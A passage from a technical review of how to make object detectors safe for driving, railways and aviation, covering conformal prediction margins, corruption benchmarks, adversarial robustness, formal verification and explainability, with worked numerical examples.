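3. Take the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90.
4. Lower the bottom edge of every future box by that score, say 14 pixels.

The proof requires the new pedestrian to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th calibration score, so the margin covers it. In general, coverage is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Without ties, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the margin is not needlessly wide. The proof does not depend on the network's quality, so a poor detector gets the same guarantee but with a larger margin.

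A box contains the whole pedestrian only if all four edges are far enough out. If each edge misses 10% of the time and the misses never coincide, 40% of the boxes fail. The probability that at least one edge misses can't exceed the sum of the four separate probabilities, so the Bonferroni correction gives each edge a miss rate of α/4:

P(at least one edge misses) ≤ 4 × α/4 = α

For 99 pedestrians and α = 0.1, the position in each sorted list is ⌈100 × 0.975⌉ = 98, so each margin is the second-largest error in the calibration set.

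It matters whether a paper reports α for each edge or for the whole box. Ries and colleagues set α to 0.1 per edge in their main experiments, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. They measured between 69% and 75%, as one would expect if several edges often miss together.

The Bonferroni correction does not account for this overlap, so its margins tend to be too wide. An alternative is to take the largest of the four edge errors for each object, sort these values, and use them to set one margin for all sides. With a 90% target, Andéol and colleagues found that a single margin of 11.9 pixels covered 96.3% of boxes, while four separate margins of 14.3 to 28.1 pixels covered 98.0%. They caution that separate margins may work better on other datasets.

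### Railway signals

Drivers on secondary French railway lines have to read signals beside the track, because in-cab signalling is too expensive to install everywhere. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, tested whether conformal margins could make a detector suitable for helping these drivers. They took 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines and set aside 700 for calibration. They used DiffusionDet, a detector trained on COCO, without further training.

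Before calibration, only 10.6% of the detected signals were entirely inside their boxes. Margins of a fixed number of pixels raised this to 92.1%, and margins proportional to the size of the box raised it to 89.4%, against a target of 90%. The 89.4% result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over many possible calibration and test sets. But the proportional margins added 22% of the box's width on the left and 21% on the right, and 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom, which increased its area by a factor of about 2.26.

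Whether such a box is useful depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A program that reads the signal's colour needs the whole lamp inside the box and can tolerate some background. But a planner that uses the box's lower edge to estimate distance would brake early for every pedestrian.

This guarantee covers only signals that the detector found. If a detector finds half of all signals and its widened boxes contain 90% of those, only 45% of all signals are inside a box. A larger study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), used 3,414 images from 41 lines and shows that choosing a detector by the size of its margins can be misleading. With a single margin for all sides, YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins. Its boxes had to grow by a factor of 1.35 in width and height on average, compared with 1.53 for DiffusionDet. But YOLOv5m also had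 the lowest average precision, at 0.23 against 0.45 for DiffusionDet. Its margins were smaller because it returned few boxes and those were accurate.

### Conformal risk control and the size of the calibration set

To include missed signals, the guarantee has to apply to whole images. Conformal risk control allows this by replacing "the margin covers the edge" with any loss L between 0 and a maximum B. The engineer chooses the loss and a setting λ, such as the margin in pixels, where a larger λ never increases the loss. The method then selects the smallest λ for which

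(ΣLᵢ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The sum runs over the n calibration images. The extra B stands for the new image, whose loss is unknown but at most B. At this λ, the average loss over all n + 1 images is therefore at most α whatever the new image turns out to be. Since any of the n + 1 images could equally well have been the new one, its expected loss is also at most α. (The full proof compares λ with the slightly smaller value that someone who knew the new image's loss could have chosen.)

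Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images, a yes/no loss with B = 1, and α = 0.1. If 99 images fail at some margin, the left side is 100/1,001 = 0.0999 and the margin passes. If 100 fail, the left side is 101/1,001 = 0.1009 and the margin has to grow. With this kind of loss, the method gives the same result as split conformal prediction.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even if no calibration image fails, the left side is still B/(n + 1), so α cannot be lower than that. For B = 1, a risk of 0.1 requires at least 9 images, 0.001 requires 999, and 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999. At the minimum size, no image can fail, so λ has to be large enough for the worst image in the set. A Bonferroni split gives each of the four box edges a quarter of the risk, so a box-level risk of 10⁻⁵ leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per edge and requires 399,999 labelled objects. The guarantee then bounds the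 risk per object, not the failure rate per hour.

A calibration set of the minimum size also gives unstable results. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but the engineer has only one. For a 90% target and continuous scores, the coverage from any one set varies with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 100 scores and 0.9 points for 1,000.

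In the larger railway study, Andéol and colleagues applied risk control to whole images with a target of 10%. One loss was the share of signals not entirely covered by boxes, and another was the average share of each signal's area left uncovered. For YOLOv5m and DETR, both without railway training, no margin met the target. If the detector returns no box for an image that contains a signal, there is nothing to enlarge and the loss stays at 1. Engineers can use this result to see that the detector misses too many signals at the chosen confidence threshold of 0.3.

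After additional training on railway images, YOLOv5m could meet the target, but only with boxes about 13 times as wide and as tall. For DiffusionDet without such training, the factor was 3.2 with pixel margins for covering whole signals and 1.6 for covering area. A stricter yes/no loss, which failed an image unless at least 75% of its signals were entirely covered, required a factor of 9.8. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether a detector's boxes are usable.

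### Calibrating the threshold, margin and labels in order

The railway studies fixed the confidence threshold by hand and calibrated only the margin. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* introduces SeqCRC, a method that also calibrates the threshold and a set of possible labels for each box.

The threshold has to come first because it determines which boxes the other two settings apply to. Suppose the pedestrian behind the van has a box with a score of 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 removes it, and the nearest remaining box may be the van's, which would need a margin of dozens of pixels to cover the pedestrian. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the pedestrian's box, and a margin of a few pixels may be enough. Once the threshold is fixed, the margin and the label set do not affect each other, so SeqCRC calibrates them in parallel.

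Using the same images for both steps creates a statistical problem, since the threshold already depends on the images that then determine the margin. Splitting the calibration set in two solves this but wastes data. SeqCRC instead computes two thresholds. The first uses B in the formula above, and the system uses it in operation. The second replaces B with 0 and keeps slightly fewer boxes. SeqCRC calibrates the margin and label set with the second threshold, so they are also large enough for the fuller list of boxes that the first one keeps.

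Andéol and colleagues offer several losses for each step:

- For the threshold, one loss is 1 whenever there are fewer boxes than true objects. A milder one is the size of the shortfall, so three boxes for four objects give 0.25.
- For the margin, one loss checks whether a set share of the objects is entirely covered. Another is the share of objects not entirely covered, and a third is the average share of area left uncovered. If the box cuts off the lowest 8 pixels of a lone pedestrian 100 pixels tall, the second loss is 1 and the third is 0.08.
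- For the labels, the loss is the share of objects whose true class is missing from the set. The set can contain every class above a probability cut-off, or the most likely classes until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

The threshold losses only count boxes. Two boxes on the van and none on the pedestrian would satisfy them, and the margin step would then have to stretch one of the van's boxes over the pedestrian.

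The expected location loss is guaranteed to be at most α_loc, and the expected label loss at most α_cls, provided both limits are at least α_cnf + B/(n + 1), where α_cnf is the limit for the threshold step. The expected value of the larger of the two losses is then at most α_loc + α_cls. The engineer must choose the limits before looking at the calibration data.

The proof also assumes that keeping more boxes never increases a loss, which is not always true. An extra box can change which prediction the program matches to an object, and the new prediction may have a better label but a worse position. SeqCRC therefore replaces the location and label losses with upper bounds that never increase as more boxes are kept. This preserves the guarantee but makes the margins and label sets larger.

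The benchmark used the COCO validation images, 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing, with DETR-50 and YOLOv8x. Measured risks were below their limits or very close to them. For a combined limit of 0.1, the best DETR results were boxes only 1.06 times their original width and height, and 1.04 labels per box. But these two results came from different rules for pairing predictions with true objects:

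| Pairing rule | Growth in width and height | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By label | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Generalised IoU | 29.1 | 46.8 |

A set of 44 of COCO's 80 labels is almost useless. The mixture gives tolerable boxes, but nearly nine labels per object. With a combined limit of 0.2, it gives boxes 1.04 times the original size and 0.9 labels on average, so some boxes have no label. The mixture therefore gave practical outputs for both tasks at once when the error limit was one in five. Results also varied by detector. At that limit, YOLOv8x kept fewer boxes than DETR but needed much larger margins, with a growth factor of 2.56 against 1.00 in their best settings.

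Many combinations of losses and rules produced boxes as large as the image. This is partly due to the labels in COCO. Annotators sometimes drew a box around each book and sometimes one box around the whole row, and they labelled a statue as a person. Margins have to grow to cover these inconsistencies even if the detector's output is reasonable. Andéol and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have used the COCO validation images to select the detectors, in which case the calibration images are not fully independent of the model.

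SeqCRC puts no limit on false alarms. In one test image the detector labelled the moon as a kite, which did not count as an error because the method only penalises objects it fails to cover. With the stricter threshold loss and a combined limit of 0.1, DETR kept an average of 26 boxes per image. A braking system that reacted to all of them would avoid most misses, but it would brake too often for the car to be drivable.

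### Margins that depend on the object

A single margin for all objects is too wide for easy ones and too narrow for hard ones. The size of the error depends partly on the object's class, such as truck or pedestrian. An engineer could calibrate a margin for each class, but a misclassified object would then get the wrong margin.

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle et al., 2024) deals with this by first computing a conformal set of labels and then using the widest margin of any class in the set. If the set is "pedestrian or cyclist" and the margins are 10 and 14 pixels, the box grows by 14. As long as the true class is in the set, the margin is at least as wide as that class requires.

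If label errors and box errors are independent, both steps succeed with a probability of at least (1 − α_class)(1 − α_box). With α_class = 1% and α_box = 10%, that is 89.1%. Ries and colleagues object that occlusion makes both kinds of error more likely at once, but show that the bound also holds if the two are positively correlated. The assumption makes little difference here, because subtracting both error rates from 100% gives a bound of 89% however the errors are related.

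Across three datasets, Timans and colleagues found that only the conformal label set and the full list of classes consistently reached the target for both labels and boxes. They recommend fixed margins when objects are similar in size and adaptive ones, such as ensemble-based margins, when sizes vary a lot.

Ensembles are slow, so Ries and colleagues use a variance head instead. They divide each calibration error by the predicted σ, find the conformal quantile q of these ratios, and give each new edge a margin of q × σ. With q = 1.5, a hidden edge with σ = 8 gets a margin of 12 pixels and a clear one with σ = 2 gets 3. Learned variances are often too large or too small by a constant factor, and this method corrects for that. If every σ is half as large as it should be, all the ratios double, q doubles, and the margins stay the same. The overall scale of σ therefore doesn't matter, but σ still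 needs to be larger for harder objects.

They tested this with EfficientDet on three driving datasets. On KITTI, the IoU between the widened box and the true box rose from 75.0% with fixed margins to 80.4% with scaled ones, but coverage of the whole box fell from 75% to 72%, so some of the improvement came from covering less. Their test of the two-step method on KITTI, with a miss rate of 5% per edge, is a fairer comparison because both kinds of margin covered 88% of boxes. The IoU was 59.0% with fixed margins and 70.2% with scaled ones. This is good evidence that conformal calibration works better with a variance head than alone, at least on data like the calibration set.

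### What an average leaves out

Suppose 90% of the images show daylight, 10% show dusk, and each contains the same number of objects. A method that covers 95% of objects by day and 45% at dusk has an average coverage of 90%, so it meets a 90% target. A driver at dusk therefore cannot use the guarantee to judge how far to trust the box around the pedestrian by the van. Andéol and colleagues cite Vladimir Vovk's proof that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Scaled margins may help at dusk if σ is larger then, but the guarantee still applies only to average coverage.

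A partial solution is to calibrate separately for each group that matters, such as each class or lighting condition. This gives a guarantee within each group, but it requires enough examples of every group and a way to recognise the group in operation. With only 30 wheelchair users in the calibration set, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed for them is 1/31 per edge, or about 13% for the whole box after the Bonferroni correction. Ries and colleagues quote a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration examples per class and say that some of their classes have fewer.

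Their test of separate calibration assumed that the true class was known. With scaled margins on KITTI, separate calibration reduced a combined penalty for wide margins and missed edges by 8.4%, with almost no change in coverage. But they weighted coverage by how common each class was, so the result provides little evidence about rare classes, where separate calibration matters most.

### When operating conditions differ from the calibration set

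The guarantee also depends on new images being exchangeable with the calibration images. This assumption is hard to meet with video, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. The railway researchers kept their images at least three seconds apart in the first study and five in the second, but a working system has to process every frame. Andéol and colleagues describe adapting the guarantee to data streams as an unsolved theoretical challenge.

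A change in conditions can do much more damage, especially to strict guarantees. Suppose the errors of one edge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels in the calibration set. A margin of 6.4 pixels then covers 90% of them. If the standard deviation doubles at night, the same margin covers only 74%. A miss rate of 10⁻⁵ would require a margin of 21.3 pixels, and doubling the standard deviation would raise that rate to about 1.6%, some 1,600 times the target. The calibration data therefore have to match the conditions of use more closely when the permitted failure rate is lower.

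Ries and colleagues report coverage under distribution shift, but they tested an easier case in which only the training data came from a different distribution. They trained a detector on BDD and applied it to CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Fixed margins covered 72% of boxes and scaled margins about 70%, both above the 60% guarantee. They split each dataset at random into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation, so the CODA margins came from CODA images. The first railway study likewise used railway images to calibrate the margins for a COCO-trained detector.

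Both results support the claim that conformal prediction can adapt an existing detector to a new setting if engineers have labelled images from that setting. Neither result shows how a detector calibrated on ordinary roads performs on CODA scenes without new labels, which is the case that worries safety engineers.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ries and colleagues suggest for future work, gives more weight to calibration images of conditions that are more common in operation than in the calibration set. If 10% of the calibration images show dusk but half of the driving takes place at dusk, each dusk image gets a weight of 5 and each daylight image a weight of about 0.56. In a set of 1,000 images, the 100 dusk images then carry half of the total weight. The engineer has to know or estimate how the mix of conditions has changed. The method cannot help with a pedestrian carrying a mattress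 if no calibration image shows anything similar.

Adaptive variants adjust the margin during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. They can keep the long-run miss rate near a target even as conditions change, although a sudden change still causes a run of misses until the margin is wide enough. They also need the true box soon after each prediction. A car might get a good approximation a few seconds later, when the pedestrian is closer and in full view, but only if it detects the pedestrian by then.

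## The case for testing and proving robustness

If fog pushes a pedestrian's score below the confidence threshold, neither a variance head nor a conformal margin can recover the detection. Robustness researchers therefore want the detector to keep finding the pedestrian when the image changes. A warning that the detector is performing poorly lets the car slow down, but the car still has to detect the pedestrian. The same image changes can also make the uncertainty estimates less reliable. A runtime monitor may reject the worst images, but this doesn't improve detection.

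Weather and worn sensors change an image a lot, while an attacker may make a very small change chosen to do the most harm. When changes are small and strictly limited, it is sometimes possible to prove mathematically that no permitted change does harm.

### Fog, snow, blur and sensor noise

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, set an early standard for testing detectors on degraded images. They took test images from PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes and applied 15 synthetic corruptions, such as fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. Their score is the average precision P over all 75 combinations of corruption c and strength s:

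mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC (falling from 80.5 to 48.6), 50% on COCO (36.3 to 18.2), and 33% on Cityscapes (36.4 to 12.2), where many objects are small.

These figures come from detectors that are several generations old, but one pattern may still matter for newer models. A stronger backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features, raised the clean and corrupted scores by about the same number of points for every corruption except blur. More elaborate layers for predicting boxes did not change the share of the clean score that remained under corruption, which stayed at about half. If the features are damaged, better box prediction can't recover the pedestrian. Mielke's tests of the newer YOLOv8 used similar corruptions.

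Michaelis and colleagues also tried a cheap remedy. They repainted each training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, which pushes a network to rely more on shape, and trained on the original and repainted images together. They then tested Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes images with realistic synthetic fog. The fog's density is its attenuation coefficient β, and a share e^(−βd) of an object's contrast survives at a distance of d metres. The last three columns give average precision:

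| β per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Original images | Original and repainted | Repainted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 100% | 36.4 | 36.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.005 | 78% | 30.2 | 32.2 | 26.2 |
| 0.01 | 61% | 25.1 | 29.9 | 24.7 |
| 0.02 | 37% | 18.7 | 26.2 | 22.5 |

Combined training recovered 7.5 of the 17.7 points lost in the densest fog, with almost no loss in clear air. It helped much less at night. A detector trained on daytime images from BDD scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, and adding repainted images raised the night score to only 22.5. The score was almost the same in rain (27.6) as in clear weather (27.8), but many of the "rainy" images just showed wet roads.

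The share of its clean-image score that a detector retains on corrupted images can be misleading. On COCO, training only on repainted images raised that share from 50% to 66%, but only because the clean score fell proportionally more (from 36.3 to 21.5) than the corrupted score (from 18.2 to 14.1). An engineer choosing a detector for foggy roads should compare absolute scores in fog, and preferably the number of missed pedestrians too.

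### Deliberate manipulation

An attack on a detector can make real objects vanish from the output, create false ones or change labels. Some attacks make the detector produce so many candidate boxes that it slows down. Researchers usually test the worst case, in which the attacker knows the whole network and can alter every pixel within a fixed limit.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image, a budget of 1 changes each value by about a seventh of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Concentrated on a 100 × 100 pixel region around a pedestrian, it allows about 1.5 steps per value, which nobody would notice.

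Their defence limits how much the network can amplify a change. A function g has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

for every input x and every change δ. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 2 could amplify a change 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't amplify it at all. LipSSD is a version of SSD, an older one-stage detector, in which nearly all layers have a constant of 1. The team applied the same idea to another detector, FCOS. They tested both on KITTI and on LARD, a collection of simulated runway images, with a budget of 1. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

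| Dataset | Detector | Clean images | Vanishing attack | Most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 20.9 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| LARD | FCOS | 96.5 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| LARD | Constrained FCOS | 88.8 | 82.4 | 37.4 |

The ordinary runway detectors are close to perfect on clean images but almost useless under attack. The constrained versions do far better under attack, though scores of 20.3 or 37.4 would still be poor for a landing system. The constraint doubles training time but adds no computation when the detector is in use.

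Adversarial training instead searches for a harmful change to the image at each training step and trains the network on the altered image. On PASCAL VOC, attacks with a budget of 5 reduced ordinary SSD's score to 1.7 or less. Adversarial training raised this to between 15.1 and 38.4, depending on the attack, but lowered the score on clean images from 78.7 to 64.1. Adding a looser Lipschitz constraint slightly worsened results against the two attacks used in training but improved them against the four others, by up to 15 points. Adversarial training alone may therefore prepare a detector better for the attacks its developers chose than for others it will meet.

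An attacker who can rewrite pixels between the camera and the detector could probably delete the pedestrian's box more easily. The results are therefore more useful as a stress test of the network's sensitivity than as a model of a realistic attack.

An attacker can use an adversarial patch without access to the car's computer. A patch is a printed pattern on a sign, a vehicle or clothing that causes a detector to miss the object carrying it or to report something that isn't there. It covers a small area but can change the pixels there as much as printing allows. If a patch of 50 × 50 pixels changes every colour value by half the full range, the change measures about 43 on the scale above. The results for budgets of 1 to 5 therefore do not show whether a Lipschitz constraint protects against patches.

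One defence, which Lébé and colleagues cite, uses an additional network to find the patch and remove it before detection. That network learns from adversarial examples, so it may miss a new kind of patch. Removing a patch also doesn't reveal what is behind it, so the detector has to recognise the person from the parts still visible.

### From a range of pixels to a range of IoU

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, so formal verification tries to prove that no successful attack exists. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), a study by Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applies formal verification to runway detection in two steps.

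The first step replaces each pixel value with an interval and passes the intervals through the network. For example, if a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, then z is at least 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 0.9 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9. ReLU, a common next operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves this interval unchanged. Repeating this for every neuron and layer gives an interval for each of the four box coordinates. This method, called interval bound propagation, needs only two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022).

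The intervals are always valid but often much too wide, because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If two neurons both copy x₁, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4], or [−0.2, 0.2]. Such errors grow from layer to layer. The CROWN method instead bounds each neuron by straight-line functions of earlier values and traces them back to the pixels, so the two copies cancel. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval propagation as the fastest and loosest method. It finds that α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lines, is slower but gives the tightest bounds among methods that do not split the problem into cases.

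The second step turns the four coordinate intervals into a lower bound on IoU. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the predicted box matches it exactly on the clean image, and each edge may move by up to 2 pixels in either direction. Moving any edge away from its true position lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The lowest value must therefore occur when every edge is at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The worst has all four edges moved inwards:

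IoU = (36 × 96) / (40 × 100) = 3,456 / 4,000 = 0.864

With all edges moved outwards, the IoU is 4,000 / (44 × 104), or 0.874. Every permitted image therefore gives an IoU of at least 0.864, well above the 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues require.

Plain interval arithmetic gives a looser bound than this exact one because it handles the intersection and the union separately. The smallest intersection is 3,456 and the largest possible union is 4,000 + 4,576 − 3,456 = 5,120, which gives a bound of only 0.675, even though no single box has both values. The looser bound is still good enough here, but on runway images with a small amount of noise it certified 25.0% of boxes, while the exact bound certified 97.2%.

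The same 2 pixels matter much more for a distant object. For a runway that appears 20 pixels wide and 10 tall, the worst-case IoU is (16 × 6) / 200 = 0.48, and the proof fails. Cohen and colleagues saw this effect on a simulated approach. Their network was unstable when the aircraft was too far from the runway, and for one image a tiny change in brightness lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

### What verifiers have handled so far

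The runway network in this study has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and three fully connected ones. It takes an image of 256 × 256 pixels and outputs one box. It has no class scores and no NMS. The team tested it on 40 images from one airport in clear weather. With CROWN and the exact IoU bound, the share of boxes with a proven IoU of at least 0.5 fell quickly as they allowed larger changes:

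| Change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every pixel | 97.2% at 0.0004 | 75.0% at 0.0006 | 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 94.4% at 0.004 | 86.1% at 0.006 | 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast | 82.5% at 0.01 | 58.8% at 0.02 | 38.1% at 0.03 |

Assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Robustness to brightness changes is easier to prove because one number describes the whole change, whereas noise can vary separately in all 196,608 colour values. A box without a proof may still be stable, since the bounds may be too loose to prove it. Plain interval propagation in the first step certified no boxes.

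The detector is also only one part of a landing system. In the design that Cohen and colleagues consider, a second network finds the runway's corners inside the detected box. They certified every box for noise up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but another team had certified the corner network on every image only for noise up to 10⁻⁸. The complete chain is therefore guaranteed on all test images only up to 10⁻⁸.

Later work has moved closer to real detectors. Lébé and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 on runway crops of 128 × 128 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes tests on a small YOLO network that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had already described. The network takes images of 52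 × 52 pixels, while a 640 × 640 image for YOLO26 has about 150 times as many pixels. It outputs five candidate boxes for each of 169 cells. A proof must show that at least one candidate still detects the same object with a high enough score after any permitted change. This property applies to the raw candidates, so it ignores NMS.

Verification works well when the input is small. The same competition includes ACAS Xu, a set of networks that output turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 test properties, either by proof or by counterexample.

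Median smoothing works for a detector of any size because it treats the detector as a black box. It runs the detector on many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the median of each box coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker's change has size ε, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original values, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The original version used 2,000 runs per image, according to Lébé and colleagues. At 42 images a second, that would take about 48 seconds.

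### Where proofs and benchmarks stop

A proof of this kind covers the neighbourhood of one image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) states that current methods can verify only such local robustness in learned detectors and that the networks' black-box nature prevents global guarantees of correctness. If a verifier certifies 39 of 40 test images, the property is still unproven for the next image. An engineer can use the certified share to estimate how often the property holds in operation, but only if the test images are representative, an assumption that also limits conformal prediction.

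The neighbourhood is also far too small to cover weather. At β = 0.02, fog removes 63% of an object's contrast at 50 metres, while the runway study could certify only 38.1% of boxes for a contrast change of 3%. Permitting more noise would not be a sensible solution, because the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of danger. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended to retain slightly more of their score under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Impulse noise does severe damage by changing only a few pixels, whereas fog changes the whole image but preserves local shapes.

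Corruption benchmarks cover larger changes, but only those on their lists. Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector handles corruptions it has not seen. They cite earlier work on image classifiers in which training on one kind of corruption did not help with others. A good average score on the 15 corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a detector will handle a different one, such as low sun on a scratched windscreen.

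Robust training can also make a system worse in ordinary conditions. Kaulen trained image classifiers so that verifiers could certify them, and Ladner and colleagues report the results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. For changes to pixel values of up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of clean images correctly and was proven robust on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 steps, 57.2% were classified correctly and 35.5% were proven robust. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on this benchmark. A detector with a similar loss of accuracy would miss more pedestrians in clear weather to gain protection against changes that may never occur.

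The loss of accuracy varies greatly between tasks, however. LipSSD lost 22 points on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, but only 3 on KITTI and 0.3 on LARD, and a version with a looser constraint matched or slightly exceeded ordinary SSD on KITTI and LARD. The constraint may reduce accuracy less on LARD because runway detection involves only one class with a predictable shape. These results are good evidence that accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, at least for narrow tasks.

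A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding causes part of the difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but real chips use numbers of limited precision. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the rules for checking counterexamples that lie very close to the limit.

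### Changes defined in physical terms

Supporters of verification reply that pixel noise was only a starting point, and that a proof can cover a physical change if a formula connects that change to the image. For example, when an aircraft moves relative to a flat runway, a geometric transformation called a homography describes how the runway's image changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) presents a framework for verifying networks against such 3D camera motions. It found vulnerabilities in benchmark networks that were not reported in earlier tests, and it includes a case study on a runway classifier, which labels images without drawing bounding boxes.

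The camera motions that verifiers can handle may still be very small. A camera-motion test in the 2026 competition uses classifiers for indoor objects and shifts of, for example, 0.01 millimetres. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six of them. By comparison, a car at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames recorded at 30 frames a second.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network being tested. In one competition benchmark, the generator produces a camera image from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 cases, and in 12 of these they found that the estimate could be too far off. Searching five input values is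 much easier than searching thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, half-hidden vehicles.

The same approach could work for fog. A standard formula for a pixel in fog is

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance. For a dark coat with J = 0.2 at 50 metres, fog with A = 0.8 and β = 0.02 raises the pixel to about 0.58. That is 475 times the largest noise in the runway table. But if the distances and A are known, the whole family of foggy images depends on the single number β. A verifier could divide the range from 0 to 0.02 into thin slices and bound the box separately for each slice. It would not have to consider the countless images in which every pixel varies independently, almost none of which look like fog.

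European aviation guidance calls for evidence on roughly this scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) quotes an objective that requires applicants to verify the stability of a trained model over its whole operational design domain, including edge cases. The paper proposes a method that checks every point of a discretised domain. This is practical for a network with a few inputs, but even the small YOLO network has 8,112 input values, so a detector's inputs would first need to be described by a few physical quantities.

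The gap would close if researchers proved that a full-size detector, including its threshold and NMS, keeps a sufficiently accurate box on a pedestrian for every fog density, distance and light level in its operational design domain. The pedestrians would have to be a representative sample, because each proof starts from a particular scene. Engineers would then need to test the same detector on real foggy roads and find no misses in the conditions the proof covers. Even one miss in those conditions would show that the fog formula, the scenes or the verifier was wrong.

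## The case for explaining detections

When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog, a robustness test records the miss but not its cause. If the network never learned what people look like in fog, engineers need more training images. If it produced an accurate bounding box whose score fell just below the confidence threshold, a lower threshold may be enough. Explainability researchers develop methods to tell such cases apart, and many also want to help the people who use, approve or investigate the finished system.

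### Who needs an explanation

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, expect four groups in aviation to need explanations. Their report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops a camera system for spotting other aircraft. A developer might want to know whether the network recognises helicopters by a brand logo. A regulator wants evidence that the training data match the conditions of use. A pilot must decide within seconds whether a warning is real. An accident investigator has much more time and starts from an output that was wrong.

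An explanation can concern the whole system or a single output. A network's weights formally explain the whole system, but nobody can follow millions of multiplications. Cima and colleagues argue that learning assurance explains the system more usably, because documented data, a controlled training process and statistical bounds on the error together give reasons to expect it to work. Explanations of single outputs mainly help engineers check during development that the network uses the data as intended, and help pilots decide in operation how far to trust a warning.

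For the pilot, the report suggests an enlarged crop of the camera image around the detected aircraft, which is much simpler than a heat map. The crop doesn't show how the network reached its result, but the pilot can use it to check whether the result is true. This only works if the detector found something. Cima and colleagues point out that missing an aircraft may be more dangerous than a false alarm, and is arguably harder to explain.

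### Why methods for classifiers need changing

Most heat-map methods were first developed for classifiers and explain one number, such as the probability that an image contains a person. A useful explanation for a detector has to be about a particular box.

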